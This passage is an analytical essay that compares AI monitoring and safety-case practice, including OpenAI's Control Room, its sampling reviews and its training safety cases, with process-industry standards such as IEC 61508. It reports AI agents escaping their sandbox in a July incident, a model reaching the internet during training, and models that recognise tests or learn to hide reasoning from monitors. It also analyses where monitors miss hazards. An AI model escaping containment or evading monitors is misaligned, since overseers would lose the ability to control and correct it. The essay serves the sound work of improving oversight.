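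The arrangement does not work when engineers cannot specify what the monitor should check. They can give it a numerical speed limit, but not a numerical threshold for telling a pedestrian from a shadow. Similarly, a conventional monitor can reject a blurred X-ray, but to detect that diagnostic software has missed a tumour, it would have to find the tumour itself.

It also breaks down when the system has no safe state. A software agent often presents both difficulties.

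### When the learned component has to be safe itself

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Car makers that follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI component, argue that its data, training and tests satisfy them, and keep checking after the cars are on the road. The specification sets no universal error rate and relies on ISO 26262 for the analysis of dependent failures. It is voluntary and provisional. ISO must convert a document of this type into another kind or withdraw it within six years.

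UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers autonomous vehicles and similar products that operate without human supervision. Philip Koopman, who warned against letting one software task check its own work, drafted the original version. A developer may choose any design and any acceptable level of risk but has to defend both in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Independent assessors then review the safety case.

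UL 4600 also requires developers to track measurements that could prove the safety case wrong. If the case assumes that a car needs its emergency brake once every 10,000 kilometres, but the fleet needs it once every 2,000, the case is wrong even if nobody has crashed. Such measurements are useful for checking a monitor because it may have to act more often long before it fails to stop a hazard. UL 4600 is also voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

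The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024, for systems that assist people or work with them. Engineers normally check aviation software by tracing the code back to requirements, which is impossible for behaviour learned from data. EASA therefore describes "learning assurance", a planned series of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Where some risk remains, applicants can add a real-time monitor of the model's output and a conventional backup. The guidance is not binding, although EASA proposed more formal provisions in November 2025. Applicants must still meet the airworthiness rules, whose limit on catastrophic failures applies to the whole aircraft system, including any learned parts.

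### European law and the code for general-purpose models

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

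Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor. If an agent takes a million actions a year and 100 of them are hazardous, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99 per cent accurate, but its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1. A separate duty in Article 9 of the EU AI Act is closer to what a safety engineer would want, because it requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, though the providers choose both. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state, which assumes that such a state exists.

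Other articles of the Act cover general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives their developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they may show compliance by other means. Signatories must report why each model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report if it stops holding. The Code suggests monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as one safeguard, but sets no maximum miss rate or test of independence.

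OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. It could therefore cover an agent that disabled its monitor inside the company. It is less clear whether it would cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, like the one behind most of July's activity at Hugging Face.

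### From release to training

Developers' frameworks have mostly tied safeguards to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, including in biology and cybersecurity, and requires stronger safeguards at two thresholds, High and Critical. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's promise to develop an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Under the plans in that comparison, senior committees review the most serious risks. Their approval establishes who is responsible but does not show that a monitor works.

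On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The monitor should run live, have high recall, page someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. OpenAI does not give a figure for high recall.

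Two of the recommendations protect the monitor's independence. Developers should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that neither an agent nor a careless employee can alter the evidence. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the software that grades its work during training. If the grader penalised suspicious reasoning, training could teach the model to leave out what the monitor looks for. That would weaken the monitor even if it shared no hardware, credentials or code with the agent.

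OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to stop work if the rate passes a threshold. This addresses a weakness that proof tests on valves do not have, since a valve cannot recognise a test.

The proposal requires several senior people, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to approve a run, and gives staff a way to record dissent. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full list a good aspiration but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. There is a statistical reason to agree, since each attempt is a demand on the monitor, and the share it stopped can't be calculated unless all attempts are counted.

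OpenAI already does part of this. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company now prepares safety cases before certain reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly. The September guidelines would cover every frontier run of this kind. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI also required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

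### Four demands from a process-industry assessor

An assessor from a chemical plant or a nuclear station would want to see a stated probability of failure on demand (PFD), a dependent-failure analysis, proof tests and control of changes. The table compares a conventional monitor built to IEC 61508 with the European rules and with what OpenAI has published.

| | Conventional monitor under IEC 61508 | AI Act and Code of Practice | OpenAI's published rules |
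|---|---|---|---|
| Stated PFD | Present | Absent; providers choose their own metrics | Absent; targets are for response times |
| Dependent-failure analysis | Present | Absent; redundancy is one option | Partial; some protections are separate by design |
| Proof tests | Present | Partial; tests before release, but no set interval for testing monitors | Partial; sampling, replays and attacks on its own safeguards |
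| Control of changes | Present | Partial; covers the system or model as a whole | Partial; a safety review at each stage |

The missing probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the largest gap. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two examples OpenAI has published of its newer monitoring at work. When the company replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, it found that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a fault in the network settings. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

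The September case is the better evidence because it happened during real work. But at 95 per cent confidence, two successes in a row are consistent with a probability of failure on demand as high as 78 per cent. Even that calculation is optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor after studying July's events, and an escape that no monitor detected could not appear on the list.

Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, goes further towards independence. It is a central service that can stop research jobs. Each job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an order to stop it. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the model because researchers often change the code of their own jobs, which makes that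 code a bad place for a critical protection. Stopping a faulty or hostile job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code.

The design also makes it harder to repeat July's mistake of running tests outside the monitoring, because a job that has not registered gets no output from the model. Registration does not guarantee that a good monitor is watching the job, so the safety case still has to establish that.

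OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service designed to stop model output if the service itself goes down. People would notice that failure at once, so a proof test should check whether Control Room, while still running, wrongly authorises a job that someone has stopped.

Stopping the model may not stop the harm. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A script that an agent has already started could therefore keep deleting files. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, the number of jobs it has stopped or the number of interventions that followed false alerts.

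The 35-second delay is a small part of the total response time. If September's breach had needed Control Room, detecting the breach and waiting for a reviewer would have taken up to 18 minutes before anyone could decide to use it. Eliminating the 35-second delay, as OpenAI intends, would help much less than noticing the breach five minutes sooner.

Even if the stop mechanism is separate, the other layers may not be independent of each other. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert. Even if this arrangement is called defence in depth, an assessor would still ask for a dependent-failure analysis of what the layers share, such as accounts, logs, suppliers and models.

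### Sampling as a proof test

OpenAI also checks some of what its monitor lets through. Under the system it described in October, classifiers screen a model's internal activity, and a random 5 per cent of what they let through goes on for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This resembles a proof test, and it has an advantage over most tests of language models because the sample comes from real work, so the model has no artificial test to recognise.

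Sampling can easily overlook misses because they are rare. Suppose the classifiers miss five hazardous actions in a year. The chance that a 5 per cent sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent, so in most years the sample would contain none. The classifiers would have to miss 59 hazardous actions before the sample had a 95 per cent chance of including one. Each miss found in the sample represents about 20 in total, so developers can use it to roughly estimate the miss rate.

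The later reviewers also have to recognise the hazard. If the classifiers and the reviewers both miss the same kind of hazard, the sample will not reveal it. Frontier training runs and the company's internal coding traffic skip the classifiers and go straight to an AI reviewer, so the sample does not test how they are monitored. Testing what the sample misses would require planted hazards.

OpenAI has its own models attack the isolation around its research systems to see whether they can escape. Like a proof test in the process industry, this can reveal faults that ordinary operation hides. To count as a proof test, the attacks would have to be repeated at a fixed interval, and testers would have to record which parts each attack exercised and check afterwards that the protections worked again.

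OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A plant assessor would also ask about smaller changes, such as raising a classifier's threshold or replacing the reviewing model mid-run. After such a change, the old test results may no longer apply, even though the agent has not moved to a new stage.

### Who checks the evidence

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will spend four months inside the company with a team of six. It will assess four claims. Three concern whether models have learned to subvert their developers' intentions or have tried to. The fourth, about monitoring, is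 that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In thezvi's view, this falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The arrangement is still better than a company assessing itself. But these assessors, unlike a nuclear regulator, cannot refuse a licence, so their influence rests mainly on what they report.

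### The objection from safety engineers

AI researchers took the term "safety case", and much of the justification for using safety cases, from older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, setting out the scope, safety objectives, arguments and evidence. That year, Anthropic published sketches of arguments that a model would not sabotage its developers' safety work, and said that a full safety case would need far more detailed quantitative assessment.

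Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that work on AI safety cases uses the term without following enough of the established method. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, decide what risk is acceptable, design controls and record their reasons as they go. In much of the AI work, developers finish a model, test it for dangerous behaviour and argue from the results that it is safe to release.

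The paper compares this with aircraft engines. Engineers test whether an engine can survive a bird strike, but the safety case for the engine also rests on hundreds of earlier design decisions. They would not call an aircraft safe merely because it had not crashed in tests. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers borrow only the name "safety case" from older industries, the success of safety cases in those industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI.

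They also find faults in the structure of some arguments. In one example, a claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. For a monitor, the missing argument might be why catching every planted attack shows that it will catch real ones, and most of the doubt is about that step. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that people fill in to approve a decision already made.

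Feakins and colleagues see significant rigour in this work's methods of evaluation, and acknowledge that some authors discuss development as well as release. They wrote before OpenAI's September proposal, which addresses part of their objection by requiring the argument before training continues. But the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, leaving out the earlier training on text and the later use of the model. Feakins and colleagues criticise a similar division elsewhere, because a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another. For instance, a model design that makes reasoning harder to read can weaken a monitor that somebody else installs a year later.

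### Whether a general-purpose model has a demand profile

OpenAI's explanation for the lower rigour is that complexity emerges with each new level of capability. A developer could argue more exactly that any single PFD would be falsely precise, because a PFD depends on the mix of hazards a monitor will meet. Engineers can estimate that mix for a reactor's protection system, but nobody can do so for a model that does legal research and configures servers on the same day, and whose successor will have new capabilities.

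The objection is valid but limited. Terrosi and colleagues found that further training of a simulated car's controller changed how well the same monitor protected the car, and driving is a far narrower task. Publishing a PFD based on an invented mix of hazards would be worse than publishing none.

But only one of the assessor's four demands depends on that mix. Developers can list what an agent and its monitor share without knowing how often the agent misbehaves. They can also test at fixed intervals whether an alert reaches a person and whether the stop command works, and they can record every change to a threshold. Nuclear engineers apply the single-failure criterion by assuming that the hazard has occurred, so they don't need to know how often it occurs either.

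Some protections also work the same way whatever the agent attempts. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. If a physical switch enforced this, engineers could assume that the agent was always trying to get out, as with the robot arm, and judge the switch by how often it failed. A complex software filter on the network would be harder to judge, because a capable agent might search for an input that gets through.

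For monitors that have to recognise hazards, developers can still publish a miss rate for each kind of hazard they have tested. Whatever the mix of those kinds, the PFD for them cannot be higher than the highest miss rate. Developers would have to treat hazards of untested kinds like July's unmonitored runs and assume that the monitor would miss them all. If such hazards make up 10 per cent of the total, no improvement on the tested kinds can guarantee a PFD below 10 per cent. The main difficulty is estimating that share, since nobody knows how to count hazards that nobody has thought of. The share is also the number most likely to change with a more capable model.

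The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also supports caution about the miss rates. The institute wrote in December that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. That is a good reason to publish figures with wide margins of error rather than no figures at all.

Around the same time, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each set capability threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. Such a threshold would give developers a fixed point at which they must discard old miss rates and measure again. OpenAI would base it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief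 scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could take up both verification and enforcement.
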